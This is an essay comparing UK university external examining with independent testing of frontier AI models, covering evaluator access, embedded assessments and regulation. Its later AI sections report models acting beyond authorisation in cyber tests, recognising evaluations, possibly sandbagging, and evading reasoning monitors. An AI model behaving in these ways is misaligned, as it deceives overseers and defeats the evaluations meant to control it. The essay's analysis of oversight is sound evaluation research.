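# What UK external examining can teach the independent evaluation of frontier AI

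## How external examining works

In external examining, a UK university asks an academic from another institution to check the standards and marking of its courses. The external examiner comments on examination papers before students sit them, reads a sample of work that the university's own staff have already marked, and reports on whether the standards are right and the marking fair. Universities have used external examiners for nearly 200 years. Outside evaluation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is similar in that a developer invites a small pool of experts to judge work that has no answer key.

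British universities need outside examiners because each university awards its own degrees. Its staff design the curriculum, set the questions, mark the answers and decide who passes. Chemistry students at two universities follow different courses and sit different papers, and no common examination puts their results on one scale. Yet both universities grade their honours degrees in the same four classes, which are first, upper second (2:1), lower second (2:2) and third. Someone comparing two graduates may well assume that a 2:1 from one university is equal to a 2:1 from the other. That is true only if the degrees have comparability, which means that the same grade stands for the same achievement across institutions, subjects or years.

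An examiner may be checking academic standards or process standards. Academic standards are the level of achievement a student must show to earn a mark or an award. Process standards are the quality of the procedures for setting, marking and moderating assessments. A department can follow its procedures exactly and still mark generously, so sound procedures do not guarantee that academic standards are being met.

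### Origins

*The external examiner* (Cuthbert, 2003) traces the practice to the founding of the University of Durham in 1832, following the educational historian Harold Silver. Durham brought in examiners from Oxford, at first just to help set and mark its papers. Their involvement also gave the outside world evidence that a Durham degree matched an established one. By the 1880s there were more universities, internal and external examiners were required to conduct examinations together, and the external examiners had moved from sharing the marking to judging the standard of courses.

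Written rules came much later. The Council for National Academic Awards, which ran its own system of external examining for colleges outside the university sector, issued guidance notes in 1980, and the committee of university vice-chancellors produced a code of practice in 1984. In 1985 the Lindop Report, an official review, criticised confusion about what external examiners were for. The colleges and universities themselves seem to have had few doubts about that. Silver found that each institution new to higher education adopted the external examiner "as a symbol of its legitimacy", much as Durham had.

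Few other countries work this way. Denmark has had external examiners since 1871, and Ireland draws some of its examiners from the UK. But Cuthbert found that the United States and Canada preferred accreditation, and that Australian universities used outsiders mainly to examine postgraduate theses.

### One examiner's year

A university that needs an external examiner for its history degree will want an experienced historian from elsewhere. It often finds one through the department's own contacts, since universities rarely advertise these posts beyond a specialist mailing list. A senior member of staff then nominates the historian. Under the University of Westminster's *Section 9 External Examiners*, for example, the head of the college secures the nomination and should seek approval for it in the semester before the examiner's work begins. The appointment usually lasts four years, and the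 university pays a fee that tends to rise with the number of students, modules and visits.

The new examiner attends an induction day or completes an online version, and receives the assessment regulations, the marking criteria and the previous examiner's reports. The examiner then reviews draft examination papers and coursework tasks, considering whether the questions are demanding enough for the level of the award and whether they test what the course sets out to teach. Timing can weaken this review, because students often need their assignments at the start of the year. The examiner may then get only an early look at the tasks, and any comments have to wait for the next round.

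The department's own staff mark the students' answers and moderate the marks, often by having a second person mark the same work. The examiner then reads a sample. On a module (one self-contained unit of a degree) with several hundred students, about 10% of the work may be enough, and on smaller modules up to 25%, so our historian might read 30 scripts out of 300. The sample normally includes firsts, fails, work from the middle of each class, and work on the borderline between two classes. The examiner gives most attention to final-year work, especially dissertations and projects. The reading takes at least a couple of days.

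The examiner judges whether the department has applied its own criteria accurately and fairly, without marking these scripts again, and normally gives only advice. If the marks on a module look badly wrong, the examiner can recommend that the department scale them up or down, usually for the whole cohort, and the exam board then decides. Changing a single mark on the basis of a sample would be hard to defend, because the work of students outside the sample would not be checked again. The role used to be broader. In Times Higher Education's *External examining is failing to uphold UK standards. Discuss*, the Durham law professor Thom Brooks recalls that when his career began in the late 1990s, examiners could read all the relevant papers and challenge individual marks. Now, he says, they generally have to change every mark in a module or none, except for dissertations, and mostly choose none.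 This is one academic's recollection, but it is consistent with current sampling practice.

The exam board, the committee that confirms marks and awards degrees, meets next. *Bachelors’ degree classification algorithms* (2025), from England's regulator, the Office for Students, describes three stages in reaching a degree result. Staff mark each piece of work, those marks are combined, typically with weights, into a mark for the module, and a classification algorithm, the university's rule for turning module marks into a degree class, produces a result such as a first or a 2:1. Some universities have two boards, a lower one for module marks and an upper one for awards, and an examiner who looks after a few modules may attend only the lower. At the meeting the examiner comments on the marking and, towards the end, gives a short oral verdict on the course and its students. How much this matters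 depends on the university. Brooks points out that where a formula fixes every degree class and the board has no discretion, most of the meeting may pass without any discussion of standards.

A few weeks later the examiner sends in the annual report. The university supplies a template, which typically asks about:

- the standard of the course against national reference points and against similar courses the examiner knows;
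- the fairness and rigour of the assessment;
- the evidence the examiner saw;
- what the department did about last year's comments.

University College Birmingham's *External Examiner's Report for 2025/2026*, due by 31 July 2026, is a current example. In it, the university thanks its examiners for their "written advice" and tells them that a pro-vice-chancellor reads every report personally. The university then replies to the examiner, often with a list of actions, and the examiner can record in the following year's report whether those actions led to any change.

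Clare Peddie, a vice-principal at St Andrews who defends the system in the same Times Higher Education feature, says that her university alone handles about 150 reports a year from 130 examiners. She roughly estimates that the whole UK has 10,000 to 15,000 examiners, who work for a small honorarium on the understanding that colleagues elsewhere will do the same for their own departments.

### Subject, chief and institutional examiners

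The historian in this example is a subject examiner, by far the most common kind. *The future of exam boards* (2026), a fact sheet from the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), a charity that works on standards across the UK, describes three roles. Subject examiners are experts in a discipline who look after particular modules or courses. Chief examiners are also subject experts but may oversee several courses across a faculty. Institutional examiners don't need expertise in the subject. Universities appoint them for their knowledge of areas such as assessment, quality assurance or digital learning, and some are not academics.

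QAA published the fact sheet in March 2026, based on a survey it circulated in August 2023. Sixty-seven institutions replied. Subject examiners reviewed student work at 97% of them and attended exam boards at 85%. The full results, in numbers of institutions out of 67, are as follows.

| | Subject examiners | Chief examiners | Institutional examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution has them | 65 | 23 | 29 |
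| They review student work and feedback | 65 | 14 | 3 |
| They review the distribution of grades | 61 | 18 | 13 |
| They attend exam boards | 57 | 23 | 20 |
| They contribute to decisions on complex student cases or irregularities | 47 | 19 | 17 |
| They contribute to complex institutional decisions, such as policy changes | 17 | 7 | 22 |

Almost every institution has external examiners who read students' work, but they seldom have a say in the university's rules. Institutional examiners are more involved with the rules. Some attend final awards boards to confirm that decisions are consistent and within the regulations, while others advise the university as a whole, for instance on its yearly analysis of degree results. Only three institutions have them look at any student work, so a university can truthfully report that an external examiner attended its final awards board even if that person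 read no scripts.

These figures count the institutions that have an arrangement and don't measure how thoroughly examiners carry it out. They are also three years old. Seven of the 67 institutions had changed their examiners' role since 2020, not all in the same direction, and 14 were considering changes. The doubts were mostly about the exam board. Many staff at QAA's workshops thought outside expertise added more before or after the board's meeting than during it. Bristol has stopped requiring examiners to attend the board, Wolverhampton now has them confirm standards after it, and Chester has redefined its examiners as external advisers. QAA found no institution that appeared to have removed outsiders from the process altogether.

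### The principles of 2022

With so much local variation, the nearest thing to a common job description is the *External Examining Principles* (August 2022), which QAA drafted for UKSCQA, the UK Standing Committee for Quality Assessment. UKSCQA brought together universities, students and the funding and regulatory bodies of the four nations. According to Vicki Stott's *What external examiners do and why it matters*, the principles followed a review that drew on a survey across 44 institutions, on more than 100 examiners and senior quality staff, and on roundtables with 170 people. Stott is QAA's chief executive and argues for keeping the system, so the problems she concedes carry some weight. The review found that examiners were often unsure whether their job was to audit procedures, assess standards or help improve the course. The Lindop Report had made much the same criticism 37 years earlier.

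Five of the twelve principles concern the examiners. They should protect standards and comparability, review courses as independent experts, help to make assessment fair and transparent, keep their own knowledge current, and support inclusive teaching and assessment. The other seven concern the universities that appoint them:

- choose suitable people and avoid conflicts of interest, which rules out reciprocal appointments and close personal links with staff;
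- train them;
- make sure that everyone understands the role;
- help students to see its purpose;
- consider examiners' reports carefully and tell them what action followed;
- support staff who examine elsewhere;
- review their own practice against the principles.

The first principle is the most important, and it gives examiners two duties. They are to advise the university, and challenge it where necessary, on whether students reach the threshold standard, the minimum achievement needed to receive the award. They are also to assure the university that its qualifications are comparable with those of other institutions. For the first duty, examiners can use published national descriptions of what a degree requires. For the second, they depend largely on knowing how other departments mark. The principles call for examiners to take part in calibration, which is organised practice at bringing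 different assessors' judgements into line, but only "wherever possible".

### Formal status

UKSCQA states that these principles are not mandatory under any of the UK's regulatory systems. The funders and regulators of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland endorse them, but England's Office for Students does not. In November 2025 the Office for Students repeated that the use of external examiners "is not a regulatory requirement" in England, and added that this left universities room to revise their checks and cut costs.

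The regulator's rules support this, with one substantial exception. Two standing conditions in the Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* (2022) deal with standards. Under condition B4, a university must assess students effectively, use valid and reliable assessments, and grant credible awards, meaning ones that reflect students' knowledge and skills. Under condition B5, its awards must reflect standards that the sector recognises. The regulator can fine or deregister a university that breaches either condition, but neither text mentions external examiners for taught courses. The guidance to B4 mentions only the choice of examiners for research students. An earlier version of the framework referred to external examiners in its guidance to condition B3, and Wonkhe, a higher education news site, noted that the reference was later removed.

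The exception is that an organisation seeking the power to award its own degrees must show the Office for Students that it makes "scrupulous use of external examiners", including in moderating tasks and marked work, and that it gives their reports a considered and timely reply. On paper, then, a new English university must demonstrate good external examining to gain this power, but could later stop using external examiners if it found another way to show that its awards were credible.

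None of the 67 institutions in QAA's survey had done so. Habit and reputation are probably part of the reason, but universities also have firmer reasons to keep external examiners. Stott notes that many professional bodies rely on examiners' reports when they accredit courses, and that some appoint examiners themselves. According to Peddie, external examiners are a key component of Scotland's current quality framework. Examiners also regularly work across the borders between the UK's nations, so an English university that withdrew would be leaving an exchange that benefits its own departments.

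In an October 2025 white paper, the government said it would work with the regulator to assess the merits of keeping external examining in England. The Office for Students' *Report from the Quality Assessment Committee* (2026), a February board paper, records the regulator's view that universities have made progress in providing assurance about standards by other means, but that the substantive concerns from a 2015 review of external examining remain.

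## Who examines frontier AI from outside, and how far the comparison holds

English universities use external examiners although no regulator requires it, and most outside evaluation of frontier AI also depends on the developer's agreement. But outside evaluation of AI is much newer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dates its support for independent testing before release to GPT-4, its 2023 model. For some years, such testing usually meant giving outsiders a short time with a nearly finished model. In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies called for slower AI development and promised, as a first step, to embed outside evaluators in their companies with much of the access that staff have.

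### Evaluators and auditors

AI evaluators and auditors are people or bodies outside the developer. An evaluator tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, while an auditor checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The same organisation can do both jobs. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published two documents about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR made its own estimate of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, which is an evaluator's work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an audit. METR checked Anthropic's published account of its July models against the company's own early warning threshold. It agreed that the risk of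 catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

The external examiner of a history degree is closer to the auditor, because they check the department's marking instead of redoing it. Most AI evaluators write their own tests. The closest match to external examining is probably the project described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's staff will review the tests that OpenAI already runs for deception and manipulation, and will read transcripts from earlier runs.

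### Who does the testing

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, names four outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR and two others, and mentions early talks with several more. Adding the government institutes and the firms that test models once they are on sale gives roughly this field:

| Body | Kind | Typical work |
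|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomy, AI research ability, risk reports; works with both OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Scheming, meaning a model covertly working against its developer |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Model behaviour, and the quality of developers' own tests |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |
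| SecureBio, Accenture | Biosecurity organisation; consultancy | Evaluators for Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Cyber and other dangerous capabilities, safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Testing before release |
| Artificial Analysis, Vals AI | Private firms | Benchmarks on released models |

Goodfire fits the list least well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. He thinks this looks much like contract work.

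### What the testers get to see

The weakest form of access is what any customer has. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, several independent testers with this access ran into its safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, when the safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal. Each tester had to choose between scoring refusals as failures and letting the older model fill the gaps, so two honest testers could publish different scores for the same model.

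Testing a model's most dangerous capabilities therefore requires a version without those safeguards, while testing the safeguards requires the exact configuration that the public will get, early enough to run the tests. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protection against cyber misuse. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final configuration.

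At least two outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that AISI found the model could attack software supply chains in simulated environments, including by writing malicious code and inventing fake identities. Apollo tested the model for scheming. MindStudio, a software vendor, says Apollo had roughly three days, though its blog appears to be the only source for that figure. If the figure is right, that is about as long as an external examiner spends on a batch of scripts.

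Anthropic summarised METR's verdict on Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), reporting that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model remained well below the company's engineers at automated AI research. It summarised the outside verdict on the later 5.1 models in similar terms.

Some evaluators see much more than the finished model, including valuable evidence such as the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents that developers use internally, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models with this text included. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing company documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

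The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 combine these kinds of access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements by Transluce and METR describe the terms of three.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing; about 15 interviews | Selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected internal tests |
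| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic could redact non-public information | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Own report, with redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

None of the three amounts to full access. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team was also small, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The gap between promised and actual access is wider at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

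Anthropic has since gone further, at least on paper. Dmytro Syzov's article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) quotes the terms Anthropic announced in October for six METR researchers, who get company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can redact only within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR had worse terms for the assessment it published three weeks later. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose this and state which conclusions depended on the missing material.

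Evaluators have gained a stronger right to publish since 2025. When METR reported on GPT-5 that year, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo still can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

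### What the law requires

Of the three main legal texts, the EU's *Code of Practice for general-purpose AI* (July 2025) is the most demanding. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own internal testing. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the external test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

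Signing the code is voluntary. The AI Act, the binding law behind it, requires developers of these models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but a company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance in another way. English universities have much the same freedom over external examining.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. These provisions allow a company to report that there was no such involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks instead of compulsory outside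 tests.

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling that pledge.

### The argument from likeness

If external examining is to teach anything about AI evaluation, the two have to be alike in the respects that make examining succeed or fail. The case for the likeness has four premises:

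1. Both rest on expert judgement, without an answer key.
2. The examined body appoints its own examiner.
3. The examined bodies compete with one another and gain from good results.
4. The examiners come from a small pool of peers.

If all four hold, AI evaluation is likely to share the weaknesses that researchers have found in external examining, unless something specific prevents them.

Turning AI test scores into a conclusion about risk takes judgement, even though a program can mark many of the tests, for example by checking whether a model's code runs or whether its attack on a dummy server worked. In METR's work at Anthropic, the result depended heavily on the method of analysis. METR's central estimate was that scores on an index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other defensible analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers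 gave 1.4. METR and Anthropic then differed over whether the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, even though METR had seen a private version of the company's report and much of its internal data.

Evaluators have even less to rely on when they assess the gravest risks. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to build assessments around such claims, so developers would need to start making them as part of the remedy. For now, an AI evaluator is arguably worse placed than the historian reading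 dissertations, who has at least seen many earlier ones with agreed grades. The premise holds for conclusions about risk, but much less well for the measurements on which those conclusions are based.

**Appointment by the examined body.** Developers appoint their embedded evaluators, as universities appoint external examiners, and in some ways they have more control than a university does. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Developers don't appoint AISI or CAISI, which answer to governments, although the GPT-5.5 episode shows that a government institute can still depend on a developer for timely access. Nor do they appoint the firms that buy access to a released model. External examining has no equivalent of these firms, because nobody can read a university's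 scripts without the university's permission. The section on independence covers how much appointment and payment bias an examiner's judgement.

**Competition and the reward for good results.** Universities compete for students and AI developers compete for customers, so both have reason to want a favourable report. For a developer, whether a high score is favourable depends on the test. A developer wants the highest score it can get on a public benchmark of coding skill, but a low score suits it better on a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because a high score there can oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release under its own safety framework.

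A lenient external examiner passes weak work, but a lenient AI evaluator may simply test half-heartedly, since a model with poor prompts, few tools and little time will seem less capable than it is. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and skimping on it yields a reassuring result even if no one misjudges anything. Both fields face pressure to be lenient, but in AI, looking only for inflated scores would miss leniency of this kind.

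**A small pool of peers.** The pool of evaluators is small. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo has assessed several of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The circle is also socially close. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, quotes METR as acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Axios, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

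The claim that AI evaluators are developers' peers is the weaker half of the premise. External examining is an exchange between working academics, whereas AI evaluators don't build frontier models. The closest case to true peer examination was a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said such exchanges are useful because no single team can explore every productive idea for a test. An external examiner is supposed to know the prevailing standard from daily work at their own institution. An AI evaluator has no such standard to draw on and can acquire one only by seeing inside several developers, as METR did in its pilot exercise with four of them.

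So the comparison holds well for judgement and for appointment by private arrangement, but only partly for incentives. The pools of examiners and evaluators are alike in size and closeness, but not in reciprocity.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The UK has thousands of degree courses and external examiners, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Researchers can therefore study external examining statistically, using large samples of marks and examiners, while each frontier release is close to a unique case. An evaluator who falls out with one AI company may also lose a large share of the available work. The advantage of having so few developers is that a single team can examine most of the field within a few weeks, whereas no external examiner sees most of the history degrees in Britain.

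The two systems differ more sharply over trade secrets. Universities routinely open their assessments to an academic from a competing university, and many regard the exchange of ideas as a benefit. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so a researcher from a rival developer could hardly do METR's job. Redaction also leaves the public with a verdict with much of the evidence missing, and later evaluators can't learn from what was left out.

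If a department awards too many upper seconds, it misleads employers and slightly disadvantages other graduates, whereas a misjudged AI model could seriously harm people who have never used it. An external examiner can also warn the exam board before the university awards the degree, but an AI model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and an outsider who receives only the model can't inspect the monitoring or procedures.

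AI evaluators have one large advantage over external examiners. A model can take the same test hundreds of times, whereas a student sits a paper once, so evaluators can measure rare behaviour. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra pursued unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) of simulated cybersecurity challenges, compared with 60 of 499 (about 12%) in an earlier configuration. Nobody could have seen that fall from a single run. Two evaluators can also repeat each other's tests to find out whether they disagree about the model or only about how to test it. They need the same model and settings, and the testers of Claude Fable 5 found that even identifying which model answered can take some searching.

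A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and external examining offers little help here. Students know when they are in an examination, which does no harm because the point is to see their best work. But a safety test often aims to learn how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real. A model that spots the test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. According to MindStudio, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the document published with a model to describe its testing) concedes that evaluators probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

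Apollo found signs that GPT-6 Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. OpenAI's system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), records more such signs, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These figures don't show how often awareness changed behaviour, since a model can notice a test and behave exactly as it would have done anyway. They may also miss cases, because a model can notice a test without leaving any trace in the text that evaluators read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

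More realistic tests may help, but embedded access also lets evaluators study how models behave outside tests. One of the claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence for that is in records of models doing ordinary work for the company's staff.

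## What "comparable standards" means, and whether examiners secure it

Degrees can be "comparable" in several senses, and external examiners are much better placed to judge some kinds of comparability than others.

### The senses of comparability

Two universities are comparable at the threshold if the weakest student who passes at one would also pass at the other. They are comparable at every grade if any piece of work would earn the same grade at both. The second claim is much stronger, and an employer who asks applicants for a 2:1 depends on it.

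Official expectations have moved towards the weaker claim. The Finch Report of 2011, a review for the universities' representative bodies, held that every course should meet a minimum standard but expected variety above it. It asked examiners to compare a course only with similar ones they already knew. The Higher Education Academy's *A review of external examining arrangements across the UK* (2015) calls this a reduced conception of comparability, next to the code of practice that came before it. (The Academy was a national body that worked to improve university teaching.)

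Even the threshold is less firm than it sounds. National documents describe what an honours degree requires in general, and "subject benchmark statements" describe what it requires in each discipline. The statements were originally going to be called "benchmark standards", but the name changed before the first ones appeared in May 2000. Some academics took the change as an admission that nobody had managed to define explicit standards for every subject. When the Academy surveyed external examiners, only 69% said the university had asked them to comment on threshold standards.

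Standards can also be comparable between institutions, subjects or years. External examining mainly checks comparability between institutions. A historian can't say whether a first in history is as hard to earn as a first in physics, and the researcher David Warren Piper concluded in 1994 that examiners who work within the norms of their own subject can't correct differences between subjects. At the Academy's regional meetings, some participants said that firsts had been too hard to get in parts of the humanities and social sciences, but no subject examiner's report could establish whether they were right. Comparison between years is harder still, because an examiner who serves for four years doesn't directly see students' work from a decade earlier.

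Finally, academic standards differ from process standards. The national code in force in 2015 expected examiners to comment on both, so a single report could cover quite different questions. Examiners were to say whether the university was maintaining the threshold, whether its assessment was rigorous, fair and in line with its own regulations, and whether its students' achievements were comparable with those at other institutions the examiner knew.

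### One course, two questions

An examiner can check whether a department followed its own rules or whether its students' work meets the common standard. Suppose the marking criteria for a history module at University A say that a 2:1 essay, which earns a mark from 60 to 69, makes a clear argument supported by relevant evidence. Staff have long accepted lecture notes and a textbook as relevant evidence. A tutor gives an essay based on these sources 64, and a colleague who marks it separately gives it 63.

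The external examiner receives 20 essays, along with the criteria, both sets of marks and the moderation records. The module easily passes on the first question because staff have applied the criteria consistently, the written feedback fits the marks, and similar essays have received similar marks.

Suppose the examiner shows the essay to colleagues at University B, whose criteria use the same words. Staff there expect a 2:1 student to have read primary sources and to weigh up historians who disagree, so they would give the essay 55, which is a 2:2. Both universities would pass it, so University A's marking is comparable at the threshold. But if most history departments read the criteria as University B does, the module fails the common standard for a 2:1. Checking the marking against University A's rules would not have revealed this, because both departments have the same rules.

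An examiner who knows only these two departments can tell that they mark differently, but not which one is out of line with the discipline. To judge that, the examiner needs to know how history departments generally mark, or to have a set of sample essays whose grades the discipline has already agreed.

A department could also fail the first question and pass the second if it skipped its second marking but happened to mark accurately.

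Examiners disagree about which question they should answer. The Academy's review describes a 2013 study, carried out for QAA and the Academy, of examiners from four disciplines. At one extreme, examiners judged the course only by their own personal standards, which might or might not match any national one. At the other, they deferred to the university's standards, checked only the process, and did not see guaranteeing standards as part of their job. The first kind of examiner might well object to University A's 64, which the second kind would approve. The next section covers the same study's test of how examiners judge actual scripts.

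### The 2015 review

In 2009 a House of Commons committee said that universities' evidence on comparable standards was not always persuasive. The Finch reforms followed, and the UK's higher education funding bodies then commissioned the Higher Education Academy to find out whether they could rely more on external examining.

The Academy reviewed earlier research and surveyed 602 external examiners. It also surveyed quality officers, the senior staff who run external examining, and received replies from 98 of the 159 UK institutions with the power to award degrees. The National Union of Students asked its own survey panel about external examiners, and 869 students answered. The researchers then interviewed 12 examiners and seven quality officers, and 74 people attended regional meetings.

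The people who run the system and work in it trusted it:

| Share who agreed | External examiners | Quality officers |
|---|---|---|
| The system is fit for purpose | 88% | 97% |
| It gives reliable assurance that standards are right | 87% | 94% |
| Comparability between institutions is a meaningful idea | 81% | 80% |
| Comparability between subjects is a meaningful idea | 71% | 82% |
| The role is now largely that of a "process checker" | 43% | 13% |

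Students were less sure. Only 36% understood how their university checked its standards against those elsewhere. Some 40% thought marking standards on their course were the same as at other universities, 34% didn't know, and 81% had never seen an external examiner's report.

The Academy concluded that there was "little evidence" that external examiners are an effective means of safeguarding academic standards. It said the system's reputation had "a fragile foundation". Much of its case came from earlier research, which had found that examiners grade inconsistently, interpret the same written criteria differently and make limited use of national reference documents. Its own survey added some evidence on where examiners come from and what they spend their time checking.

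Universities tended to appoint examiners from institutions like themselves. The Russell Group, an association of large research universities, drew about 80% of its examiners from research-intensive institutions. Institutions that mainly teach drew an average of 62% from other such institutions and only 8% from the Russell Group. If the two groups had drifted apart, so that a 2:1 was easier to get in one than in the other, most examiners would see only work that matched what they were used to, and they would sincerely report that standards were comparable. In the survey, 73% of examiners believed that the examiners in a discipline share a view of standards. The Academy thought this confidence was "possibly misplaced", and some examiners also had doubts. One asked "How would we know?" and wanted the chance to compare similar work from different institutions. Another called comparability an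 illusion that the sector needed to maintain.

The figures on process checking are harder to interpret. Quality officers design the role, and 82% of them rejected the idea that reporting on procedures mattered more than reporting on comparability. Yet 43% of examiners said the role had largely become process checking. One explanation is that universities still ask for a judgement on standards but give examiners little time, material or authority to make one. Another is that some examiners don't separate checking standards from checking process. Some described the process when interviewers asked how they checked the standard of students' work. Whatever the cause, the drift is serious, because external examining is typically the only outside check on what students have achieved.

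The Academy's verdict of "little evidence" means that nobody had shown the system to work. It doesn't mean that standards vary wildly, or that they would be no worse without external examiners. The Academy didn't measure comparability directly by having the same people mark scripts from many universities. Nor could it compare similar universities with and without external examiners, because practically all universities have them.

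The trust figures are weak evidence too. Many respondents came from mailing lists for people involved in external examining, so they were judging a system they took part in. The Academy acknowledged that people with a particular interest or concern may have been more likely to reply.

The words "fit for purpose" may explain some of the gap between the trust in the system and the verdict on it. The Academy agreed that the system served some purposes well, such as checking that assessment is fair, spreading good practice and giving a department a "critical friend". An examiner with those purposes in mind could reasonably have called the system fit for purpose. But this can't explain the whole gap, because almost as many respondents agreed that external examining gives assurance that standards are right. The research supports that narrower claim much less than the people in the system supposed.

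The Higher Education Quality Council, a forerunner of QAA, had already said so in 1996, concluding that nobody could plausibly call the system effective in calibrating standards across higher education. Neither body's findings led to the system's abolition. The Academy recommended keeping external examiners and strengthening their role, partly because support for it was overwhelming and most people preferred it to an inspectorate or a common curriculum.

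### The government's review since October 2025

The UK government reopened the question in its October 2025 white paper on education and skills, which made the review of external examining part of a wider reform of degree awarding powers. This could matter because the rules on those powers contain England's one substantial requirement to use external examiners. The government also promised to build up evidence on the system's effectiveness "or otherwise", and to consider how far rising grades reflect eroding standards rather than better teaching or assessment.

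According to Stott, QAA's chief executive, the skills minister Jacqui Smith had already called the system "inward-focused" at a Wonkhe event and questioned its objectivity and consistency. The regulator's committee on quality then discussed external examining in January 2026, at its members' request. In the resulting board paper, the Office for Students stands by the concerns of 2015. It gives the degree outcomes statement, in which a university analyses its own degree results, as an example of progress elsewhere. But the 2015 review is the only study of external examining that the paper cites, and the committee members' opinions on how well the system works are exempt from publication. The paper therefore shows that the regulator has not changed its mind, but adds little to the evidence.

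Stott defends the system mainly by arguing that it is useful and that England would do damage by leaving it. She says external examiners challenge course teams in ways that universities don't always manage internally, and that audiences abroad value the extra assurance. She thinks grade inflation is the wrong reason to target external examiners, since universities ask only a third of them to comment on classification algorithms. She proposes a UK-wide review, led by QAA, of how well universities have put the 2022 principles into practice.

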